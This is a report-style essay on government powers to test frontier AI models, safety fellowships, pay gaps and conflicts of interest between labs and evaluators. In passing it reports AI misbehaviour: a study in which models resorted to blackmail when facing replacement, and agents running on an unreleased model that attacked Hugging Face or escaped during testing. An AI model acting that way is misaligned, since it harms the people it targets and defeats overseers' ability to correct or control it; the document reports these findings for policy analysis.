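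## Whether governments can test models without the companies' consent

Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the legal power to demand access to a frontier model and fine a company that refuses. It had apparently not used this power by late November. Britain has tested many more models, but only with the companies' permission. The United States has no general right to test a model either, though in June 2026 its government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market within a day.

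### Britain's voluntary tests

The AI Security Institute has no legal power over AI companies. It can test an unreleased model only if the lab agrees to terms and gives it access, and the lab can decline access to the next model. In August 2025, Time magazine reported that Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it that March. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise on safety. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It faced no penalty because no law required it to share the model.

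Other labs have given the institute earlier access to their models. In November 2024, the institute and its American counterpart published a joint report on their pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and the American team had got past its built-in safeguards in most cases. A second joint report, on OpenAI's o1, followed in December. The companies had the findings before launch, but the reports were published four weeks after the Claude model's release and 13 days after o1's.

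The institute has published much of what it has learned since then only in aggregate. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models but mostly didn't link results to particular labs' models. Since early 2024, the institute's policy has been to publish selected results, withhold proprietary and security-sensitive details, and never declare a model safe. That is reasonable for a body that tests whether models can help build weapons. But when the institute publishes nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether the tests went well or never took place.

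### From agreements to an executive order

Testing in the United States also began with the companies' consent. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI under which it would get access to their major new models before and after release. The institute would suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would be the industry's main contact in government and would concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on foreign AI systems. The institute's voluntary testing agreements with companies survived the change. That summer CAISI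 found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which together could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day, so voluntary testing can be useful when the company wants to hear the result.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order giving several agencies, including the National Security Agency and CAISI's parent body, 60 days to design a voluntary framework for early government access to AI models (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a developer may ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help choose those partners. The government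 must protect the developer's intellectual property and other confidential information.

According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a classified test of hacking ability determines which models the framework covers. A model that was mediocre at hacking would therefore not be covered, even if it was skilled at deceiving its developers. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate, but the public has no right to see them.

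Trump's AI order only partly resembles the Biden-era requirement he revoked in January 2025, although PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* likens the two. The Biden order made companies report the results of their own safety tests, whereas Trump's invites them to hand over the model and expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

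Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a much stronger tool when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Late that evening the company disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

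The controls lasted 18 days. Lutnick withdrew them on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and access returned the next day. Until then, outside researchers could not use either model, and this was not Anthropic's decision. British government testers are also foreign persons, so on its face the letter barred Anthropic from serving AISI without a licence.

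Lawyers doubted that the letter had a sound basis. Export law covers the transfer of goods and technology abroad, and a Harvard Law Review essay calls it a strained fit for answers a model might give a foreigner. The category that would have covered model weights was part of a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government did not publish the letter. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, described it as "standardless". The controls ended too quickly for any of these questions to be settled.

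While the controls were in force, the administration also put pressure on OpenAI. On 26 June the company confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of organisations that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to this as the best route to a wider release but objected to making it the long-term default. METR, which had no power over the release, also published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June.

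### Is the American system a licensing system?

The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but has not published it. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes the framework's scope, citing people familiar with the matter. It covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, which in practice probably means those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It might not cover Meta or xAI's owner, SpaceX, and it exempts American open-weight models. Testing is voluntary, but executives said skipping it would be risky.

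In a Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Critics on the right largely agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created involuntary preapproval from the start. The Cato Institute (2026) calls it "a licensing system in disguise" and expects companies that refuse testing to face retaliation. It considers the system worse in some ways than formal licensing, because a company has no clear decision to challenge.

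A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), ChinaTechNews' repost of the CNBC report. But the same report says the administration had begun to dictate which companies and agencies could use the newest models, a decision the labs used to make.

"Licensing" fairly describes the order's practical effect on the three companies most likely to be covered. A lab that has seen a rival lose two products overnight will probably hand over its next model when asked. The government therefore has more leverage over access than Britain's does, though neither has a legal right to test models. That leverage serves a narrow purpose, because the order's published terms don't cover how a lab uses models internally or whether its monitoring works, the subjects that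 METR and Apollo Research consider most important.

### What the EU's code asks of outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, but it does not require them to involve outsiders. The commitment to involve outsiders comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Most of the relevant developers have signed, though Meta refused in 2025. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

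Signatories agree to have qualified independent outsiders test a model as well as testing it themselves, with two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. It must score no higher on tests of general and dangerous abilities, and there must be no new way for it to cause serious harm. A smaller version of an existing model could qualify, but a new flagship generally could not.
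- The company looked early for a qualified evaluator and could not appoint one. A public call open for 20 business days counts as a search. The company must then treat the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty about the model.

The second exception could matter a great deal, because few organisations can do this work and the company initially decides whether an applicant is qualified. The exception might apply just because METR and Apollo are busy.

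Where the duty applies, it gives evaluators better terms than most have had. The company must give them access, as appropriate, to the model version with the fewest safeguards, the model's written reasoning and its internal activity. It may not store or analyse their test runs without their express permission. The evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the company.

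The code makes it harder for a company to go without outside evaluation, but the company still chooses the evaluator, and the duty gives the evaluator no right to publish. The company publishes a summary of its own report on the model if this is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and it may remove sensitive commercial information.

### The Commission's right of access

The Commission's own powers do not depend on the code. It can first demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must consult a board of member states before any evaluation, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

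These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with worldwide annual turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion for refusing access.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules, which go well beyond anything a lab has publicly offered. The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code and every level of access that the company's employees have. OpenAI did not give Transluce employee-level access even after Altman had promised it. The Commission can also make a company switch off any logging of what the testers do, so that the lab cannot watch the tests and prepare its reply.

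The regulation is stricter than AEF-1 about experts' ties. The Commission must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with the company or another AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. This covers recent work and ties to competitors, two gaps that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. It might also count against METR, Apollo and Transluce, which have all had agreements with labs, though such a contract does not automatically rule an expert out. The company can object to an expert on specified grounds, but the Commission decides.

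Appointed experts must keep business secrets confidential, so even an expert who can read a lab's weights without the lab's permission could be unable to publish the most important evidence.

### What the Commission has done so far

Until August the Commission depended on the companies' goodwill for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that in spring 2026 OpenAI offered access to a new model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not got as far. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, then said the Commission would ensure access once its powers began, if necessary. On 1 June the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic. The approaching August deadline may well have helped, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

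The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A week later, the Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes these letters as a step that can precede a formal investigation. On 11 September, Regnier said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

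In November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter that urges the EU to move from information requests to evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The signatories, who include Stuart Russell, object that the most demanding rules rely on what companies declare about themselves.

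Limited staffing is one likely reason for caution. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect. If each assessment needed six people, as Apollo's at OpenAI did, six assessments at once would occupy the entire unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the campaign group Pour Demain wants at least 160 staff supervising these models by 2030. Outside experts could fill part of the gap, but many of the qualified ones already work with the labs.

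It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on an unreleased model, and the Act is mainly about models that companies put on the European market. If it does not cover unreleased models, the strongest legal right to test will not apply to some of the most worrying ones.

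The Commission can also get information from employees. The AI Office has a secure channel through which people who work with AI companies can report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. An OpenAI employee who is afraid to talk to an embedded evaluator may find this channel safer. Signatories of the code also promise to promote a healthy risk culture. One example the code gives is not retaliating against people who report systemic risks to the authorities, but it does not make this a separate commitment.

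### California and New York

Neither of the two main American state laws requires outside testing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. When they release a model, they must also disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing it, but they can comply by disclosing that none did. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

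New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. Changes negotiated by the governor brought it close to California's law. Under these laws, a lab may hire an evaluator to avoid embarrassment, which helps somewhat, but nobody gains the right to test its models without its consent.

| Arrangement | Legal basis | Who may refuse | What may be published | Record of use |
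|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | Agreements with labs | The lab | Selected results, without sensitive details | More than 30 models by December 2025 |
| US early access | Agreements and the June 2026 order | The lab, at some risk | No duty to publish; some tests are classified | Several models since 2024 |
| US export controls | Export law, on disputed grounds | Nobody, short of a court challenge | Government did not publish its letter | Two Anthropic models, June 2026 |
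| EU code of practice | Voluntary code under the AI Act | Labs that do not sign, or that meet an exception | The lab's own summary | Most relevant developers have signed |
| EU evaluation | Article 92 of the AI Act | Nobody, without risking a fine | Findings, minus business secrets | No known evaluation by late November 2026 |
| California and New York | State law | Any lab, since outside tests are optional | How far outsiders took part | California since January 2026 |

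### Independent of the labs, dependent on a government

Public testers have advantages over private ones. Taxes pay for most of their work, so their salaries do not depend on the financial success of companies like Anthropic. They can also use classified information, such as nuclear weapons data, that a charity could not legally hold. And a company cannot punish the European Commission for a harsh report by denying it future access.

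AISI and CAISI lack that last protection. They need the labs' cooperation for each new model, as METR does, and they have hired senior staff from the same companies. Geoffrey Irving, who began leading the British institute's research in 2024, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, the American institute's first head of AI safety, had led OpenAI's work on alignment. Hiring from the labs is less of a concern than it may first seem, because hardly anyone else knew how to test such models, and a former employee with no shares has little to gain from protecting an old employer.

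The governments' own aims are a more serious problem. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day it announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. A damning report on a lab's models would embarrass ministers who had praised the lab as a partner. There is no evidence that ministers have suppressed such a report, but the institute's publication policy would make it hard for outsiders to find out.

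American politics has affected testing more visibly. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It could test them without permission because the weights were public. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI dominates. The tests may have been sound, but the Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, also promotes American business.

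The dispute with Anthropic shows that a government can also be too hostile to a lab, rather than too close to it. According to Rozenshtein, the June letter rested on contested technical facts and personality conflicts, at a time when Anthropic was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court. Officials can use a safety finding against a company they dislike, and labs that fear this will be less candid with government testers. Amodei has argued that governments should be able to block dangerous models on the basis of third-party assessments, with protection against political favouritism, but the June letter included no such protection.

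Britain's access to models may now depend on the US government as well as on the labs. Conner lists as an open question whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose early access to a Claude or GPT model even if the company was willing to provide it. The EU would be in a stronger position because it can order access and fine a company that refuses. But an American lab that received such an order and could not get US permission would have to break US or EU rules, or keep the model out of Europe.

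## Fellowships, salaries and careers

Labs, evaluators and government institutes hire from the same small group of researchers, and newcomers often join that group through a fellowship. The fellow spends a few months on a research project under an experienced mentor, then applies for jobs with a paper and the mentor's reference. A lab may fund the fellowship, supply the mentor or make the job offer, and sometimes does all three.

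### The labs' own fellowships

Anthropic first announced the Anthropic Fellows Program as a six-month program for 10 to 15 people. The fellowship now lasts four months, and Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Anthropic's researchers pitch projects that fit the company's research priorities, and each fellow chooses one and develops it with a mentor.

The University of Chicago lists the fellowship's terms as $3,850 a week plus about $15,000 a month for computing, or roughly $67,000 in pay and $60,000 in computing over four months. At those rates, 200 fellowships would cost about $25 million, two and a half times the size of the 2023 AI Safety Fund. The real cost could be quite different because the first fellows were due to stay longer and may have had other terms.

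Fellows mostly use open models and public interfaces, so a foundation could pay for much of the same work, but it would be harder for it to offer a mentor from Anthropic or a route to a job there. Over 35 per cent of fellows from past cohorts have joined Anthropic to work full-time on safety. If that figure covers all 200 fellows, at least 70 have joined. For comparison, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found 85 technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Anthropic says it has helped many more fellows work on safety elsewhere but gives no number.

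The hiring rate may have fallen slightly as the programme grew. Anthropic said in an earlier version of the advertisement that over 40 per cent of the first cohort had joined the company, but in a cohort of 10 to 15, one person changes the rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. The publication rate also looks lower, at over 65 per cent for the whole programme compared with over 80 per cent for one earlier cohort, but recent fellows have had less time to publish.

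On 6 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot Safety Fellowship for outside researchers, with desks at Constellation, the Berkeley centre where METR also works. OpenAI asks each fellow to produce substantial research, such as a paper or a dataset.

| | Anthropic Fellows Program | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Size | More than 200 fellows since early 2025 | One pilot cohort |
| Length | Four months | Nearly five months, to 5 February 2027 |
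| Pay | $3,850 a week | A monthly stipend |
| Computing | About $15,000 a month | Credits for OpenAI's models and other support |
| Models and systems | Mostly open models and public interfaces | No access to internal systems |
| Mentors | Anthropic researchers | OpenAI researchers |
| Later joined the lab | Over 35 per cent of past cohorts | No record yet, as the pilot is still running |

The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two internal safety teams, superalignment and AGI-readiness. A fellowship usually takes months to plan, so the timing doesn't show that OpenAI was responding to the article. But the fellows are outsiders on five-month terms with no access to internal systems, so they can't replace a permanent team inside the company.

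Anthropic's scheme also no longer covers only safety. USC Viterbi (2026) lists five tracks for the cohort starting in January 2027, including reinforcement learning and the performance of machine learning systems, and skills in both are useful for making models more capable. If Anthropic reports a single hiring rate for all five tracks, that rate will not be comparable with the earlier figures for safety fellows.

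### Lab mentors in independent programmes

A newcomer who chooses an independent programme may still work under an employee of a frontier lab. MATS, the best-known of these programmes, matches fellows with mentors in Berkeley and London. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021. MATS lists eleven organisations that employ its mentors, three of which are frontier labs (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), but does not give the share of mentors who work at each.

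Lab staff supervise entire streams of the MATS programme. MATS's *Anthropic* page describes a stream run by a group of the company's researchers, who pitch projects much as they do in Anthropic's own fellowship. An earlier cohort had a joint stream, MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream*. Fellows in these streams frequently receive funding and further mentorship after MATS ends, and often take jobs at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI.

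MATS reports that 75 per cent of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. At the start of 2026, it reported about 80 per cent of 446 fellows. The share could have fallen because the newest graduates have had less time to find jobs. MATS lists 24 organisations that have hired alumni, of which four are frontier labs and one, the British AI Security Institute, is a government body. MATS doesn't list how many people each organisation hired, so the list doesn't show whether most graduates end up at labs.

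Surveys of earlier cohorts add only a little detail. MATS found that 61 per cent of the fellows who stayed for its extension programme in 2024 were working full-time on AI safety within five months, and 33 per cent were doing independent research. When MATS surveyed alumni from before winter 2023–24, three said they worked on AI capabilities, including two at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

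Some former fellows now test the labs' models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, had Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, as his MATS mentor. Joseph Bloom, who leads work on model transparency at the British institute, learned from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Such ties are unsurprising, and there is no sign that either has gone easy on a mentor's employer, but even evaluators who take no lab money may owe part of their career to someone at a lab.

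### The first job

A mentor's opinion matters more in AI safety than in most fields. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described a shortage of senior people, each of whom can supervise only a few juniors well. Organisations therefore look for recruits who need little supervision, and they trust a reference from a known safety researcher more than a degree, an interview or even a publication. MATS presents this as a summary of impressions rather than a measurement.

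A fellow with a mentor at Anthropic may therefore need the mentor's good opinion to get a job at METR or the British institute, as well as at Anthropic. The mentor might well admire work that was damaging to the company, but the fellow couldn't be sure of that and would have a reason to hesitate before publishing it.

In a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year. He said that FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, was doubling and the whole field was growing by about 25 per cent. At those rates, a team that tripled from 5 per cent of the field's staff would have 12 per cent a year later. These are rough spoken estimates, and no team can triple for long, but they suggest that Anthropic was taking a growing share of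 the available people.

Fellowships are still hard to get into. Kidd thought that Anthropic's fellowship accepted about 2 per cent of applicants, compared with around 7 per cent at MATS.

### The pay gap

Evaluators compete with labs for the same people but have less money. METR told donors that lab pay limits its hiring. It has explained that it can't simply hire cheaper staff because it needs people who can assess labs' arguments about the safety of their models. These arguments increasingly depend on fine details of how a lab trained a model and built its safeguards, and most people who can follow those details could work at a lab.

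The available figures mix advertised salaries with estimates:

| Job | Yearly pay | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Research scientist, FAR.AI | About $100,000–170,000 | Kidd's estimate, January 2026 |
| Research stream lead, METR | $250,000–450,000 | Advertised base salary, late 2025 |
| Member of technical staff, METR | $286,000–503,000 | Advertised pay, spring 2026 |
| Security engineer, METR | $328,000–579,000 | Advertised pay, summer 2026 |
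| Junior software engineer, frontier lab | About $350,000 | Kidd's estimate, January 2026 |
| Average OpenAI employee | $1.5 million | Shares only, 2025 |

METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", which is plausible given these numbers. Its advertised salaries have also risen. The range for a research lead in late 2025 was 11 to 13 per cent below the range in the *Member of Technical Staff* listing a few months later, which merged that job with METR's other research roles. The highest range is in METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security* listing, which is for a different kind of work.

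Most of the pay gap comes from stock. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 people. The midpoint of METR's salary range for technical staff is about $395,000. Someone who earned that salary at OpenAI and received the average stock pay would make about $1.9 million, nearly five times as much as at METR.

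This probably overstates the gap for a typical safety researcher. The average covers all jobs at OpenAI, a few very large packages can raise it, and employees cannot yet sell their shares on a public exchange. Kidd guessed that mid-level safety staff at the labs earn over $1 million in total compensation, but said he had no private data.

As a nonprofit, METR has no shares to offer. Matching OpenAI's average in cash would cost it an extra $15 million a year for every ten researchers, nearly twice its total expenses in one earlier year. The $71 million in commitments it raised in the first part of 2026 could cover this for a while, but only if METR spent much less on everything else.

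Competition with the labs also makes independent research more expensive. Before benefits, $10 million would pay 25 researchers for a year at the middle of METR's salary range, or 59 at $170,000. Smaller nonprofits are affected most, because they can lose staff to METR as well as to Anthropic.

Shares can also keep people from leaving. Employees' shares usually "vest", or become theirs to keep, in stages, and employees who quit lose whatever has not vested. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His resignation post had over 115 million views by then, and giving up the shares made it harder to dismiss him as self-interested. Shares didn't keep Coxon, but his case doesn't show how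 many others stay for theirs, because people who quietly wait to vest don't make the news.

### Moves between labs, funders and evaluators

Two well-known people from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, now work at Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, first went to a think tank, the Carnegie Endowment. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he welcomed the chance to work with a network well outside his usual one. He later joined Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith moved there directly in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that he would help design Claude's character and constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave.

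These moves create personal ties between a funder and a lab whose models the funder's grantees study. Carlsmith had led a research team at Open Philanthropy, but two of the colleagues he mentions joined independent groups in the same year. Tom Davidson went to Forethought, a research nonprofit, and Lukas Finnveden went to Redwood Research.

Former lab researchers have also gone on to scrutinize AI companies from outside, including Beth Barnes at METR, Geoffrey Irving at the British AI safety institute and Paul Christiano at the American one.

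People have moved in both directions, but the named cases are too few and too prominent to show a trend. A useful count would record everyone who joined or left a lab's safety team each year and where they came from or went. Anthropic's fellowship hiring record is better evidence of a flow towards one lab, although many of those fellows were new to the field and did not leave an independent job to go there.

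### Carlsmith's case for joining a lab

Carlsmith thinks the technology that Anthropic and its rivals are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He joined Anthropic anyway, and many safety researchers at labs would probably share his reasons.

He argues mainly that a lab can do useful things that outsiders cannot do, or cannot do as well. It can study its own frontier models and publish the results, set an example for the industry, and warn the public about dangers with unusual credibility. He thinks Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do these things, and that the benefits outweigh the harm it does by speeding up the race. He is less sure of this than he would like, and he distrusts any argument that relies on Anthropic accepting crippling commercial losses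 for the sake of safety.

He does not think the decision depends entirely on whether the company does more good than harm. He knows people whose safety work he thinks is valuable even though their employers are probably making things worse. He also wanted to see how well his fairly abstract plans for aligning AI would work in practice.

Carlsmith lists the objections too, and some of his answers are better than others:

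- **Restraint.** Some people think safety advocates should concentrate on slowing AI development, and that they can do this best from outside. He replies that the world also needs research on making AI safe, and that a lab's own evidence of danger can help the case for slowing down.
- **Speech.** He agreed with Anthropic that it would approve his public writing about his work there, and that he could write freely about everything else if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He keeps its communications staff informally updated about his plans. If he ends up writing much less than he wants to, he will treat it as a strong reason to leave.
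- **Concentration.** Anthropic already employs a great many safety researchers, which could encourage groupthink and make people less willing to criticise it. He accepts that he is adding to the problem.
- **Endorsement.** The public may take his move as proof that Anthropic is safe. He wrote the post partly to prevent this, and it says that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence.

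His answer on speech is unusually specific, and other researchers could ask for the same terms. He acknowledges that informal pressure remains. He showed the post to the communications teams of both his old and new employers before publishing it, and readers can't know whether this affected the wording. He has no real answer to the concern about concentration, which is that the field can end up too dependent on one company even if each researcher has a good reason to join it.

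### Shares as a conflict of interest

Carlsmith accepts that owning shares could make an employee less willing to support measures that would hurt the company's business. He plans to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, but he expects some risk of bias to remain.

One reader asked why Carlsmith would take shares in Anthropic, since his work could lead him to conclude that further training of Claude was unsafe, and he would then lose money if the company agreed. Carlsmith answered that he would accept the shares for now and might give them up later. He did not want to refuse such a large sum lightly, partly because he could donate it and partly for the sake of his own security and family.

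He also raised the possibility that labs could pay safety staff entirely in cash, at the same total value. This would be a much better policy than expecting individuals to refuse their shares. A researcher who turns down stock takes a very large pay cut, and if all safety staff were expected to do so, people less interested in safety would choose better-paid capabilities work. Cash would remove the direct financial stake in the company without cutting pay, though an employee could still fear losing a generous salary.

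An Anthropic employee who holds shares defended the practice in the same discussion. The employee had pledged half of the shares to charity and reported never noticing the money influence a decision. The employee also argued that someone who gave up their shares would lose only about 1 per cent of their charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed, because colleagues planned to give far larger sums to similar causes. Another reader replied that people are often unaware of what biases them, and the employee agreed that outsiders could reasonably suspect this.

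The 1 per cent argument justifies one person keeping their shares, but it makes the overall conflict of interest look worse. If it is right, a safety researcher at Anthropic with no shares would have nearly as strong a reason to want a high valuation, and so would a nonprofit researcher who hopes for donations from Anthropic's staff.

### Does the hope of a lab job soften criticism?

In Bak-Coleman's story, an evaluator is offered a job at four times their salary. This is less exaggerated than it sounds, since OpenAI's pay is nearly five times METR's in the comparison above. Carlsmith, who has no incentive to exaggerate the problem, also lists people's reduced willingness to speak out against Anthropic among the downsides of concentrating talent there.

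Lab supervision hasn't prevented fellows from publishing uncomfortable findings. One Anthropic project tested 16 leading models in simulated companies and found that models from several labs would resort to harmful acts, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict between goals. But the criticism was of the models rather than any company's conduct. A fellow who wanted to investigate whether Anthropic had kept its safety promises would probably have trouble finding a mentor there.

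Defenders of lab careers reply that people inside a company can change it. Another Anthropic fellow developed a way to block whole classes of new jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic says the method became a key component of its ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter protections it applies to models with more dangerous abilities. Few outside researchers could get a safeguard into a product so directly. Karnofsky argues more broadly that a lab can develop cheap safety measures for others to copy, and can test policies that regulators could later require.

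A company decides how long its safety employees keep their influence. An employee who has spent years building trust with managers can lose it in a reorganisation. OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team less than a year after opening a grant programme under the team's name.

The other defence is that some necessary skills are hard to learn outside frontier labs. MATS's interviewees distinguished safety research from building safety into products, which requires engineers to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. MATS concluded that this work "cannot be studied outside frontier labs". Fellowships do little to supply people for it, because labs mostly give these jobs to engineers they already employ.

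Evaluators would gain a lot if more people learned these skills at a lab and then left, but the pay gap makes leaving expensive.

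## Whether dependence changed what the field studies and says

Grants, model access and the hope of a lab job all give safety researchers reasons to stay on good terms with the labs. It is much harder to tell whether these reasons have changed what anyone studies or writes. A field can drift towards its sponsors' interests without anyone giving an order, in at least four ways:

| | How it works | Evidence that would show it |
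|---|---|---|
| Selection | Funders back groups that already hold views they like | Equally good groups get less money if their work implies that a lab should slow down |
| Self-censorship | Researchers leave out criticism that could cost them a grant, access or a job | Anonymous surveys, named testimony, or first drafts that are harsher than the published versions |
| Agenda-setting | Labs draw researchers to certain topics by supplying money, tools or data | Researchers change topics after they start working with a lab |
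| Control of publication | A company blocks, delays or never releases a finding | Contracts, leaked documents, or internal results that contradict published ones |

Contracts document the labs' control of publication fairly well. Evidence for the rest is thin, and much of it comes from outside AI safety.

### Topics at labs and universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative AI papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. The researchers used an OpenAI model to help classify the papers, and counted 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities as work on safety and reliability.

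The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. The universities did most of the research on bias, such as unjustified differences in how a model treats people of different races or incomes. The researchers also searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers, including those not about safety, for words linked to high-risk uses and harms. About 4 per cent of the companies' papers matched, compared with 6 per cent of the universities'.

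This gap is small, and only a few subjects account for it. Dividing the paper counts by each group's total output gives these shares:

| Subject | Companies (1,527 papers) | Universities (3,578 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Finance | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Persuasion, addiction, sycophancy and reward hacking | 0.4% | 0.4% |
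| Audits, standards and disclosure | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Copyright | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 1.6% | 0.8% |

Three of the six universities have medical schools, which could explain much of the difference on medicine. The difference on misinformation is harder to explain innocently, because the companies' own products can produce it. But the shares were almost equal on persuasion and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter its user), which could also embarrass a company. The companies published a larger share on errors, which their customers care about. Some of these counts are too small to support strong claims in either direction, with only six company papers on persuasion and related behaviour.

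The sample also has faults. The researchers give its size as 9,439 papers, but their own table suggests that this counts the safety papers twice and the real total is 8,261. An OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations is missing, and the researchers did not collect papers from Meta's website. These gaps probably affect the study's citation counts more than its findings about topics.

A bigger limitation is that the study compares employers rather than funders. A university researcher may have a grant from a lab, and nonprofits such as METR and Redwood are not in the sample. The results therefore describe what labs choose to study, which may differ from what they lead others to study.

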